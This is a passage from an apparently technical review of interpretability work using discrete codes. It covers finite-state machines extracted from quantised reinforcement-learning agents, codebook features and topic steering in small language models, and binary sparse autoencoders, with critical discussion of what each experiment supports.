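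If 316 patterns stand for four states, many of the patterns must be equivalent, and substituting one equivalent pattern for another shouldn't change the network's decisions. An experimenter can use the reduced machine to predict which code substitutions should change those decisions and which shouldn't. Koul and colleagues did not test such substitutions. Their evidence is that the quantised network performs well and that the machine extracted from it is the right one.

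### Extracting and minimising a Moore machine

To extract a machine, the experimenter runs the quantised network and records the previous memory pattern, the observation pattern, the new memory pattern and the action at each step. Each distinct memory pattern becomes a state, and each distinct observation pattern becomes an input symbol. The experimenter then uses the records to fill in a table of which state follows each combination of state and input, leaving blank any combination that never occurred. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action.

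Suppose a game loops endlessly through four frames, a, b, c and d, and the agent responds with up, stay, up and down, respectively. The extracted table might look like this.

| Current state | Its action | Next state on frame a | On b | On c | On d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | – | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | stay | – | – | 3 | – |
| 3 | up | – | – | – | 4 |
| 4 | down | 1 | – | – | – |

Minimisation looks for the smallest machine that agrees with every filled cell. Two states can merge if they have the same action and no frame sends them to states that must stay separate. States 1 and 3 can merge because both have the action "up" and no frame occurs in both rows.

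| Current state | Its action | Next state on frame a | On b | On c | On d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | up | – | 2 | – | 4 |
| 2 | stay | – | – | 1/3 | – |
| 4 | down | 1/3 | – | – | – |

Frames a and c now lead to the same state and have no conflicting entries, so they can merge too. The final machine has three states and three observations. Each observation appears to determine the action regardless of the previous state, so a reader would probably conclude that the agent does not need memory.

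That conclusion depends on how the table's blank entries are filled. The original table fits both an agent that responds to each frame and one that ignores the frames and counts to four. Koul and colleagues used a 1959 algorithm by Paull and Unger designed for tables with missing entries. Random strings fill in much of the table in the grammar experiments, but most of it stays blank in a game that always unfolds the same way.

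### Six Atari games

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to agents they had trained on six Atari games. Each agent received small greyscale images and had a memory of 32 numbers. The games were deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same frames. The table gives the best-scoring of four quantised versions for each game, or one of the best where several tied.

| Game | Original score | Quantised score | States before and after minimisation | Observations before and after |
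|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 → 24 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 → 6 | 1,921 → 27 |

In Breakout and Space Invaders, the quantised networks were clearly worse than the originals, even after fine-tuning, because reconstruction was poor in rare situations. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original agent did this, but the quantised one waited until the game timed out. A machine extracted from the quantised agent therefore lacks this behaviour.

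The Pong machine had three states, one for each action, and ten observations. The current observation alone determined the next state. Koul and colleagues concluded that this agent, like the one in Amnesia, made no meaningful use of memory. They concluded that the Freeway and Bowling agents, whose machines had only one observation, did not use what they observed to choose actions. The Freeway agent always moved up. The Bowling agent played a fixed opening and then repeated a loop of actions, which wasn't obvious from watching it play. The other three agents seemed to use both memory and observations.

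The evidence is stronger for Bowling than for Pong. In Bowling, every screen produced the same observation pattern even before minimisation, so the recurrent part of the network received a constant input. The network still scored 60 without fine-tuning. Quantisation had in effect ablated the screen input, which shows that the original network could reach its usual score without information from the screen. The claim about Pong comes from the minimised table. The full table had 373 rows and 372 columns, or about 139,000 cells, and a deterministic game can fill only a small fraction of them. Much of the reduction to three states probably came from blank cells, as in the four-frame example.

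### Decision points and functional pruning

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), including two members of the same group, later found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimisation made the machines hard to interpret, because it merges states by logical compatibility, regardless of what is happening in the game. In Boxing, frames in which the agent lands a punch, takes a punch or stands away from its opponent all triggered transitions out of the same state.

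They went back to the full machines and looked for decision points, states where the next state depends on the observation. Minimisation can create decision points where there were none. In the four-frame example, no state in the first table has more than one successor, but the merged state 1/3 has two. In Boxing, minimisation turned a machine with 1,274 states and no decision points into one with 19 states, all decision points.

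To make the full machines readable, Danesh and colleagues drew each unbranched sequence of states as a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent entered only once and merged parallel arrows. These steps change the drawing and leave the agent's behaviour alone. They then used a second procedure, functional pruning, to find out whether the remaining decisions mattered:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at a decision point.
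2. Delete the least common branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send the machine down the most common branch instead.
3. Replay the game. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat for the other branches and the other decision points.

If only one branch remains at every decision point, the machine is an open-loop controller, which plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen.

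| Environment | Decision points before pruning | After pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Seaquest | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
| CartPole | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

(These are the results for the smaller of two quantiser sizes.)

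The agents for all seven Atari games had no decision points left, and their scores did not fall. Danesh and colleagues got the same result with agents trained by R2D2, a different learning algorithm, including a Space Invaders agent that scored about 51,000. But the initial number of decision points depended partly on the quantiser. With larger quantised layers, the first Space Invaders agent had 35 instead of 102.

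The observations did matter in the last three environments in the table, which are control problems with some randomness. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the pruned machine mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right, depending on how the pole is moving. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points. The craft's motion varies from one attempt to the next, so a fixed sequence of engine firings can't land it.

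Lunar Lander also revealed a problem with minimisation, which should leave a machine's behaviour unchanged. The minimised machine scored 165 instead of the full machine's 180.4, and 147 instead of 204.9 with larger quantised layers. A likely explanation is that new landings reached combinations of state and observation missing from the recorded table, and minimisation had filled those gaps badly.

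### Two readings of Pong

Koul and colleagues had concluded that a Pong agent needed no memory, whereas Danesh and colleagues concluded that theirs needed no observations. After simplification, one of their Pong machines had a single decision point. The machine reached this point once per round and then entered one of three loops of actions. They found that two frames that sent the machine into different loops were almost identical. An attention method, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a difference in the network's features, highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles.

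The ball starts each round in a slightly different position depending on whether the round is odd or even, and the machine used this difference to choose its loop. A person looking at that attention map would probably assume instead that the agent was aiming. After pruning removed all but one of the loops, the agent still won 21 to 0. Danesh and colleagues compare such an agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or an even number.

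The two conclusions are compatible if they concern what is needed to win. In a deterministic game, one controller can look up an action for each frame while another counts steps and ignores the screen input. Both produce the same actions and therefore receive the same frames, so replaying the game from the same starting point can't distinguish them. For the same reason, pruning can show what is needed to achieve the score without showing what the network computes.

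A machine with no decision points may still come from a network that depends heavily on screen input. The lack of decision points shows only that each state was always followed by the same next state, which is bound to happen if each state always occurs with the same frame. Danesh and colleagues note that pruning isn't meant to preserve logical equivalence, but they also write that the Boxing policy relies on memory instead of observations, which a lack of decision points can't establish.

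To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could pause the quantised network mid-round and replace its memory pattern with one from a different moment, leaving the screen unchanged. An agent that looks up actions by frame would carry on as before, whereas one that counts steps would jump to another part of its sequence. Holding the observation pattern constant would instead test whether the agent's actions depend on what it observes. Neither paper reports this kind of test for Pong. A cruder alternative would be to delay the ball by a few frames, since a pure step counter would then move the paddle at the wrong time.

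Danesh and colleagues also tried the method on Atari games with added randomness, where it largely failed. Different episodes shared some states, but most states appeared in only one episode. The researchers suggest that the quantiser may be inadequate, or that the agents really do store many separate action sequences and follow whichever best matches the current situation.

### Proofs about the extracted controller

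Some researchers extract finite-state machines because they are much easier to check than neural networks. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) adapts the quantised layer of Koul and colleagues for agents that see only part of their environment. In its introductory example, three positions look identical to the agent. A controller with one memory state always makes the same move in all three and reaches the goal with probability one third. With two memory states, it can alternate between two moves and meet a requirement to reach the goal with at least 90% probability.

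The procedure extracts a controller, combines it with a mathematical model of the environment and calculates the exact probability that the controller meets a requirement, such as reaching a target without hitting an obstacle. If the controller fails, the procedure checks how random the choices are in the situations responsible. Nearly random choices suggest the network needs more training, and more decisive choices suggest the controller needs more memory. In the largest navigation problem, which had 160,000 states, the extracted controller used nine memory states and met the requirement with probability 0.98.

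This guarantee covers the controller and holds only as far as the model of the environment is accurate. It doesn't extend to the original network, which may act differently. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) states that its equivalence proofs apply to the discrete controllers it extracts, and carry over to the neural ones only under additional conditions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second network, with a discrete memory, to imitate the original network's actions. Changing a memory state in the second network therefore tests only that network.

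### Robots with quantised memory

Recent work on robots uses discrete memory mainly because it improves performance. The controller in *Remember what you did?* passes its memory through a codebook of 128 codes. In one simulated task, it has to push a block into three goal regions in any order without repeating one, so it must remember which goals it has visited. The full system succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 60% for a version trained without the codebook and 56% for a controller with no memory.

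These figures compare separately trained systems with different architectures. They show that quantisation helped this robot learn, but not that a particular code stands for "two goals visited". To test that, an experimenter would replace the code for one visited goal with the code for two and see where the robot went next.

Another result from the same robot bears on the difference between information that can be read from its memory and information it uses. The experimenters first trained the memory to reconstruct the robot's past actions, then fine-tuned it together with the part that chooses actions. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 80% to 94% but made past actions harder to read from the memory, with the reconstruction error rising from 0.35 to 1.46.

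In *Beyond Short-Horizon*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open safes by following rules that the current camera image doesn't reveal. Their system encodes the past positions of the robot's joints with a codebook of 256 codes, then clusters these into a smaller set. On a rule with eight steps, the success rate depended on how many codes remained.

| Memory given to the robot | Success rate |
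|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Raw joint positions | 0% |
| 256 codes | 20% |
| 32 codes | 35% |
| 4 codes | 45% |
| 2 codes | 30% |

Across 20 rules, adding the four-code memory raised average success from 25.0% to 56.3%. Wang and colleagues argue that a coarse memory removes noise and keeps the stage of the task, and their plots of codes over time show similar sequences across attempts. But they don't substitute one code for another, so the match between codes and stages remains a correlation. The memory can also have many more than four states, because the robot receives a sequence of 40 codes, which can carry up to 80 bits.

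*MemoWM* (2026) stores each observation as 1,024 discrete values and can leave some of them out. The evaluation compares answers based on this reduced memory with answers based on the complete quantised memory. This is closer to an ablation, but because the baseline is already quantised, the comparison doesn't measure anything lost when the system first quantised the observation.

In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much an agent has to remember and compare that with how much information its codes carry. In their main task, a robot briefly sees two independent cues, one for which side of an object to grasp and one for which slot to put it in, and then has to wait. It needs 2 bits of memory until it grasps the object, 1 bit until it places the object and none afterwards.

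To make this precise, they group together histories that call for the same action now and for the same actions after any future that the histories share. If $\Gamma_t$ is the group at step $t$ and $O_t$ is the current observation, then in the simpler cases the least possible memory is the conditional entropy

$$H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t),$$

which is the average number of bits needed to identify the group for someone who can already see the observation. If the code $C_t$ contains everything required, the surplus is $H(C_t \mid O_t) - H(\Gamma_t \mid O_t)$.

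In these agents, the only internal variable that passes from one step to the next is a single code, typically from a codebook of 16. Among the agents whose codes contained the required information, those trained in the ordinary way had codes that carried 2.00 bits before the grasp, almost exactly the minimum. In another task, the robot could have remembered which of 512 masses an object had, although the mass never affected the right action, and its code carried 0.03 bits during the grasp. Codes with so little surplus information would be good candidates for substitution. Replacing the code for "left side, first slot" with the one for "left side, second slot" should change the placement without changing the grasp.

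Li and colleagues use information measures, probes and task success instead of such swaps. Because the code is the agent's only internal memory, success at a task that requires memory is some evidence that the agent uses the code. When they removed this restriction by attaching a quantised readout to an ordinary recurrent network and leaving its continuous hidden state in place, the codes carried only 1.06 of the required 2 bits. The hidden state carried the rest of the history, bypassing the codes.

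Even a robot with a single internal carrier can also store information in the position of its body. It might, for instance, lean towards the correct slot while it waits and later read the answer from its posture. If an experimenter swapped the code after the robot had leaned, the placement might not change, even if the original code had caused the lean. Li and colleagues use separate probes to look for information stored this way.

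## Switching topic codes on in language models

Ordinary text has no list of true states to check codes against. An experimenter who finds a code for football can't calculate what a language model should predict when that code is active, the way they could for state 17 of the hundred-state process. In the second half of their study, Tamkin and colleagues therefore ran a looser test, checking whether switching on the codes for a topic makes a model write about it. This is an early result, published in October 2023 and based on models that were small even then.

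### The accuracy cost in two small models

The first model has one layer and 21 million parameters, and writes children's stories in the style of TinyStories, a collection that another language model generated. The second is a 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a set of good Wikipedia articles. For the topic experiments, they used versions with codebooks only on the attention heads and eight active codes per codebook ($k = 8$).

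| Model | Codebooks | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 21 million | None | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| TinyStories, 21 million | Attention, k = 8 (used for topics) | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| TinyStories, 21 million | MLP, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| WikiText, 410 million | None | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| WikiText, 410 million | Attention, k = 8 (used for topics) | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| WikiText, 410 million | Attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
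| WikiText, 410 million | MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| WikiText, 410 million | MLP in 16 groups, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| WikiText, 160 million | None | 2.72 | 46.75% |

(The models without codebooks had the same kind of fine-tuning, so the comparison is fair.)

The one-layer model lost little accuracy, but the larger model lost 3.8 percentage points, which put it level with an ordinary model less than half its size. The larger model's loss rose by 0.33 nats, which means its average uncertainty went from the equivalent of about 11 equally likely tokens to about 15. According to a summary of the study by Tamkin and colleagues, accuracy usually falls by less than 5%. For the larger model, this is true only in percentage points, since 3.8 points is 7.6% of its original accuracy.

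### What the codes respond to

Tamkin and colleagues guessed what each code does by reading passages in which it was active. In the WikiText model they found codes for months that follow a preposition, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. The TinyStories model had codes for negative emotions, fighting and fire. A code did not always fire on the obvious word. For example, the fighting code might fire on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. They suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. An experimenter who replaced codes only at "quarrel" could therefore miss the fighting code.

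These examples use codes that a reader can interpret. Most codes in the one-layer model made sense to a reader, but according to the Stanford AI Lab summary, many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

### Inserting a topic

To find topic codes, Tamkin and colleagues first kept only the codes that were active on more than half of the tokens in some sequence, because a topic lasts for many words. They then read other passages that activated each remaining code and picked the codes that seemed to follow a single topic.

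To steer the model, they switched the chosen codes on at every token of the prompt and at every token the model then generated. They did this in two ways:

- In the "one code" version, they removed the active code that was least similar to the head's activation and put the topic code in its place. If a head had several codes for the topic, they replaced that many of its eight active codes.
- In the "all codes" version, they replaced all eight active codes in the head with eight copies of one topic code.

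They counted a text as being about the topic if it contained a word from a short list.

| Model | Topic | No steering | One code | All codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| WikiText | Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| WikiText | Film | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| WikiText | Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |
| TinyStories | Dragon | 2.5% | 65.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Slide | 2.5% | 95.0% | – |
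| TinyStories | Friend | 42.5% | 75.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Flower | 0.0% | 90.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Fire | 2.5% | 100.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Baby | 0.0% | 90.0% | – |
| TinyStories | Princess | 40.0% | 87.5% | – |

The name "one code" is a little misleading. The football experiment used 18 topic codes spread over only eight heads. For video games, 18 codes sat in four heads, so on average the experimenters replaced more than half of the active codes in each head. Still, 18 codes are only 0.6% of the 3,072 that are active for each token across the model's 384 attention codebooks, which have eight active codes each.

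The steered texts are often strange but mostly grammatical. Given a prompt about a war being fought, the model wrote about a game and its reviews when video-game codes were switched on. With football codes, it moved on to the All-America Football Conference in 1946. Given a prompt about a team winning something, the model with song codes wrote about a Grammy for a gospel album.

### What the football result supports

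The rise from 7.5% to 95% is large, and it is hard to explain why football words became so common unless the inserted codes had something to do with football. The codes can make the model produce the topic, so they are more than passive readouts, but it is difficult to say how much more, for several reasons.

One reason is the way words were counted. The video games list contained only the word "game", so a report of a chess game would count. The football list included "player", "trophy" and "league", which suit many sports. The princess list included "king", so if the search also matched parts of words, "looking" and "making" would have counted too. Such false matches might explain some of the 40% baseline. They would also inflate the steered figure, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

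A text also counts as a success if it contains just one listed word. Suppose the texts were 100 tokens long and each token had the same independent chance of being a football word. Raising that chance from about 0.08% to 3% would raise the share of texts with a football word from 7.5% to 95%, even though 97% of the tokens would still be off the list. Once the model has written "football", its own text also keeps it on the topic, as it would in an ordinary model without codes. Measuring the next-token distribution right after the codes go in, as Tamkin and colleagues did for the state machine, would separate the direct effect of the codes from the effect of the model continuing its own text.

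The samples seem to be small, since every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 texts per condition. If so, with a single code switched on, the count rose from 8 texts to 13 for songs and from 11 to 17 for films, and chance could plausibly produce either increase. The increases for football and dragons are far too large to be due to chance.

The 2023 paper compares steered text only with unsteered text. It doesn't report runs with random codes or with another topic's codes. This matters less for football, because random codes are unlikely to fill a text with stadiums and trophies. But "friend" is common in children's stories, and almost any disturbance that made a story more generic might raise its rate. A stricter control would insert the song codes and the football codes in separate runs and count both song words and football words in each. If each set of codes raised only its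 own words, the labels would be much more convincing. Random codes would also show how much of the incoherence in the steered texts comes from disturbing the heads, regardless of which codes are inserted.

The stronger intervention also inserts a sum that ordinary inputs never produce, and that sum may be far too long. If all codes were equally long and at right angles to one another, a normal sum of eight would be $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times as long as a single code, while eight copies of one code would be 8 times as long. The inserted vector would be about 2.8 times as long as the sums the later layers normally receive (less if the codes point in similar directions). One copy barely changed the film and song rates and eight copies changed them a lot, so the choice between the two versions works as a rough strength setting, even though fixed-strength codes were supposed to remove the need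 to search for the right magnitude.

Tamkin and colleagues note that the topic often appears many words into the text, at a point where it fits. This could mean that the codes carry a general topic, which the model introduces where it fits the story. But a simpler mechanism would produce the same delay. If a dragon code merely added a constant to the score for the word "dragon", the addition would matter only where a noun like that was already plausible. This simpler account is a serious candidate in the one-layer model, which does very little computation after its attention heads. An experimenter could test between the two accounts by checking whether the code also raises the scores for related words such as "scales" and "cave" before any dragon has appeared.

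The experiment tests whether the codes are sufficient to produce a topic, not whether the model normally uses them to choose one. To test that, the experimenter would give the model a passage about football, withhold the football codes and see whether the continuation changes topic. It might well stay on football, because the other heads could still detect the topic from the words of the passage. In ordinary text, the topic codes may simply reflect a topic that the preceding words have already determined.

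The 2024 conference version by Tamkin and colleagues adds steering of pronoun gender. Pronouns allow a sharper test than topics because the hypothesis predicts a specific change, from "he" to "she", and little change to the rest of the sentence.

### Comparing codes with neurons

Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether codes detect features of text better than single neurons. They collected codes that seemed to fire on simple, recognisable patterns and wrote a regular expression (a text-search pattern) for each. For a code that seemed to fire on years beginning with 2, for example, the expression matched a 2 followed by three digits. They compared each code with the best single neuron in the network at the same recall, as they had for the state codes in TokFSM. On average, the codes had over 30% higher precision.

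The codes had an advantage in this comparison because Tamkin and colleagues wrote the expressions to fit codes that they already found interpretable. They acknowledge that this could favour the codes slightly, but argue that searching every neuron makes up for some of the bias. (They put the number of neurons at 410 million, but that is the model's parameter count, and the model must have far fewer neurons.) The bias could be more than slight, because a neuron that cleanly detected a feature that no code captured would have been left out of the comparison. It would be fairer to list the features first and then look for the best code and the best neuron for each.

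Single neurons are also an easy baseline to beat, since superposition gives good reason to expect them to do badly. Sparse autoencoders are a more interesting comparison because they were designed to deal with superposition.

### Points and directions

A sparse autoencoder and a codebook layer both rewrite an activation $a$ as a sum of learned vectors $d_i$:

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

In a sparse autoencoder, each strength $z_i$ can be zero or any positive number, and $b$ is a constant vector. A codebook layer has no $b$, and exactly $k$ of its strengths are 1 while the rest are 0. Tamkin and colleagues describe this as a difference between features as directions, which can be weaker or stronger, and features as points, which are either present or absent.

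A scale is useful if the feature has degrees, but values on it can be hard to interpret. If a "sadness" feature has a strength of 0.52, the text may be mildly sad, or the value may reflect uncertainty about whether the text is sad at all. Even if the strength is higher than on 90% of inputs, the feature may or may not be present.

A feature's label tends to be less reliable for its weak activations than for its strong ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. One feature fired inside Python documentation strings at most strengths, but at its weakest it fired in all sorts of contexts. A person who read only the strongest examples would label it a code feature. If they then set it to zero, they would also remove whatever its weak activations were doing elsewhere.

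Points avoid this problem at the price of gradedness. They also differ from directions in what else gets through during an intervention. The usual way to steer with a sparse autoencoder is to set one strength to a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuild the activation and add back the error the autoencoder had made in rebuilding the original. Because the rebuilding is a plain sum, everything else cancels and the new activation is

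$$a' = a + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $f$ is the chosen feature. So the intervention adds a multiple of one direction and leaves the rest of the activation as it was, including anything the autoencoder failed to capture. In a codebook model, by contrast, replacing all of a component's active codes replaces everything it passes on, though only in a network that fine-tuning has altered.

### Forcing strengths to be zero or one

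Experiments can test whether feature strengths carry much information. Quirke and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders that keep the $k$ strongest features at each token and set each to 1. They did the same with transcoders, which have a similar structure but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They kept the language model fixed.

To score interpretability, a language model read examples of a feature, wrote an explanation, and then used the explanation to predict where the feature would fire on new text. By this measure, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones in every layer tested. But inserting a binary transcoder into the language model being studied raised its loss more than inserting a continuous one did, so the activation strengths had carried information the model could use.

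Some of that information seems to have moved elsewhere. In one layer, the most active binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than a tenth. These very frequent features tended to be hard to interpret. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fired, the continuous versions came out slightly ahead instead.

The weighting matters because one feature that fires often can outweigh many that fire rarely. If 99 clear features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and one obscure feature fires on half of them, 99% of the features are clear, but the obscure one accounts for about five in six firings. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network's mixture of meanings may be impossible to remove completely, and that pushing it out of weak activations moves it into frequent, unreadable features. This is a hypothesis, as they haven't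 traced the information from the weak activations to those features.

The TinyStories codebook has a few codes that are active extremely often, and topic steering doesn't show what they do. An experimenter who looks only at rare, readable codes could overestimate how interpretable the whole layer is.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the frequent features. Its autoencoder also limits every unit to 0 or 1, and training penalises units that fire often across a batch of inputs, as well as pairs of units that fire together. Cho, Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They report that it removes the overly frequent features and yields more interpretable features than other methods. Their figures mostly support the claim about interpretable features.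 In layer 11 of the smaller model, they found 3,882 features with some interpretability, compared with 2,540 for a standard autoencoder that keeps only the few strongest activations. In layer 5, however, the standard autoencoder had more, with 2,614 compared with 2,249.

The average quality of the binary features was lower, at 0.36 against 0.44 in layer 11. Cho and colleagues say this is because their method picks up complex features that are hard to put into words. That may be right, but features that don't mean much would also lower the score.

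They also discuss what happens to graded quantities. A colour value can't fit into one bit, so they expect a binary autoencoder to spread it over several units. In a variant of their method, they combine groups of $C$ units into one number before rebuilding the activation:

$$h = \frac{1}{2^C - 1}\sum_{j=0}^{C-1} 2^j b_j,$$

where each $b_j$ is 0 or 1. Two units then give the four levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Going from one unit per feature to four cut the reconstruction error from 0.0110 to 0.0066, while the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. This is what one would expect if some of the single-bit features had been pieces of graded ones, although a coarser grouping could also lose features for other reasons. It also supports the concern that a codebook may spread a graded variable such as sentiment over several codes, so that switching one of them changes it only partly.

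Cho and colleagues also ran a small steering test. They took the average difference in binary features between prompts with eight worked examples and prompts with none, kept the 256 largest differences and added the corresponding vector to the model's activation. This improved the model's sentiment judgements on film reviews more than the same procedure did with other autoencoders. The result shows that the binary features are useful for building a steering vector. It doesn't show what happens when one feature goes from off to on, because the average differences are usually fractions and they also scaled the vector by an adjustable strength.

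### Do readable features make good handles?

Quirke and colleagues sorted features into groups by interpretability score, with roughly the same total number of firings in each group, and removed one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had the same effect on the model's loss, and only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger one. Over most of the range, then, features that people can easily label affect the loss no more than features they can't. This is a reason to be cautious about hand-picked topic codes, which are chosen for their clear labels.

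Removing a feature and steering with it are different tests, and the evidence on steering is more favourable. In early 2025, however, a benchmark called AxBench seemed to show that sparse autoencoders steered poorly. In AxBench, a model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the experimenter tries to steer it towards a concept such as baseball. Another model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders, and asking for the concept in the prompt did much better.

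Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that much of the problem lay in the benchmark's labels, which language models had written after looking at examples. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by subject, and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. From these, they kept the features that scored well on a separate estimate of how strongly each one affects the output. Steering Google's Gemma 2 with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting.

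Jørgensen and Hansen chose features partly by their effect on the output, which makes good steering more likely. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the best sparse autoencoder features than about such features in general. But they report that features chosen only by how well they matched the tags were also surprisingly good at producing the labelled concept. They also left one of the two layers they studied and four of the eleven Stack Exchange sites out of the tuning, which guards against some overfitting.

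Their procedure also shows roughly how many trials it can take to choose a continuous strength. For each feature, they generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths between 100 and 575, or 400 answers in total, because different features worked best at different strengths. The earlier benchmark had used one strength for all features. A codebook model would need far fewer trials, though the gap between one copy and eight in the football experiment suggests that it would still need some.

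The 95% for football can't be compared with any of these scores. Tamkin and colleagues counted keywords and did not rate fluency, so nonsense that mentioned a stadium counted as a success, whereas on AxBench it could score zero. Their WikiText model also continues text and was not trained to follow instructions. A direct comparison would need a codebook and a sparse autoencoder for the same model, with the same topics and raters, and features chosen with equal care.

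## Codebooks fitted to language models that are left unchanged

Fine-tuning a network around a codebook changes the network, so swapping codes tests how the fine-tuned network computes. The result applies to the original only if both networks compute in the same way. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since two networks can reach the same score through different computations. This problem affects both the football codes in the WikiText model and the codes for the hundred states. More recent work avoids it by leaving the language model unchanged and fitting a codebook to its activations.

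### What happened when the original network stayed frozen

In the hundred-state network, codebooks on the attention heads preserved far fewer legal transitions when the original network was frozen than when it was not. Codebooks that Tamkin and colleagues trained on the frozen network for reconstruction alone did even worse.

| What training could change | What the training rewarded | Legal transitions |
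|---|---|---|
| The network and the codebooks | Prediction and reconstruction | 96.39% |
| Only the codebooks | Prediction and reconstruction | 58.48% |
| Only the codebooks | Reconstruction | 43.44% |

The frozen network made illegal transitions 42% of the time, compared with 4% for the fine-tuned network. Picking states at random would make about 90% of transitions illegal, so the frozen network's codes still carried useful information.

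The clean codes in the fine-tuned network therefore come partly from the fine-tuning. The original network may still have a variable for the current state, perhaps in a graded form or one that needs several codes per head. Errors may also build up, because the network has 16 attention heads and a frozen layer can't adapt to errors from earlier codebooks. To test whether fine-tuning preserved the variable, an experimenter could make the same change of state in both networks, swapping codes in the fine-tuned network and copying activations between walks in the original, and compare how the predictions shift.

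The network was frozen in both of the last two rows, so the difference between them comes from how the codes were trained. Codes trained only to reconstruct activations favour the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. This matters for the methods below, which train their codes mainly on reconstruction and never on the language model's predictions.

### A codebook between two layers

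To fit a codebook without changing the language model, researchers run the model as usual, record its activations and train a separate autoencoder on them. The model's behaviour stays the same, but the codebook is not a bottleneck, because the continuous activations still pass to the next layer. The codes only label activations until an experimenter writes a change back into the model and runs it.

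Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, fit a codebook between two layers of a frozen model. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, replaces each activation at one layer with a code and uses the code to predict the activations four layers later. They chose to span two layers because the residual stream carries the same features from layer to layer, so single-layer analyses find the same features repeatedly. They used layers 8 and 12 of BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to classify text; layers 28 and 32 of LLaMA-2-7B; and layers 32 and 36 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, whether comments were toxic and which of four topics a news item covered.

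An encoder first mixes the activation $x$ with a learned transformation of it,

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\text{LN}(Wx + b),$$

where LN is layer normalisation. The mixing weight $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.5, which keeps the result close to the model's own activation. The quantiser then picks one of 400 codes. During training it chooses at random among the five nearest, with probabilities

$$p_j = \frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i/\tau}},$$

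where $d_j$ is the squared distance to code $j$, the sum runs over the five candidates, and $\tau = 1$. With the earlier four-code example, the activation (2,1) has squared distances of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The quantiser would pick (1,1) about 71% of the time, (1,0) about 26% and (0,1) about 3.5%. The randomness is meant to keep more codes in use, but in tests on RoBERTa and film reviews, always taking the nearest code gave a very similar spread of codes.

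CLVQ-VAE's decoder, a six-layer transformer, receives the codes but can also attend to the encoder's output from before quantisation. This second input bypasses the codes, so the decoder could predict the later layer quite well even if the codes carried little information. Garg and colleagues argue that the extra input handles low-level detail and lets the codes represent broader concepts. When they removed the extra input, the codes became more alike in eight of nine settings, and removing a code's direction did less damage in seven. These results support their argument if the damage is a good measure of a concept's importance.

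### Removing a concept from the input to a probe

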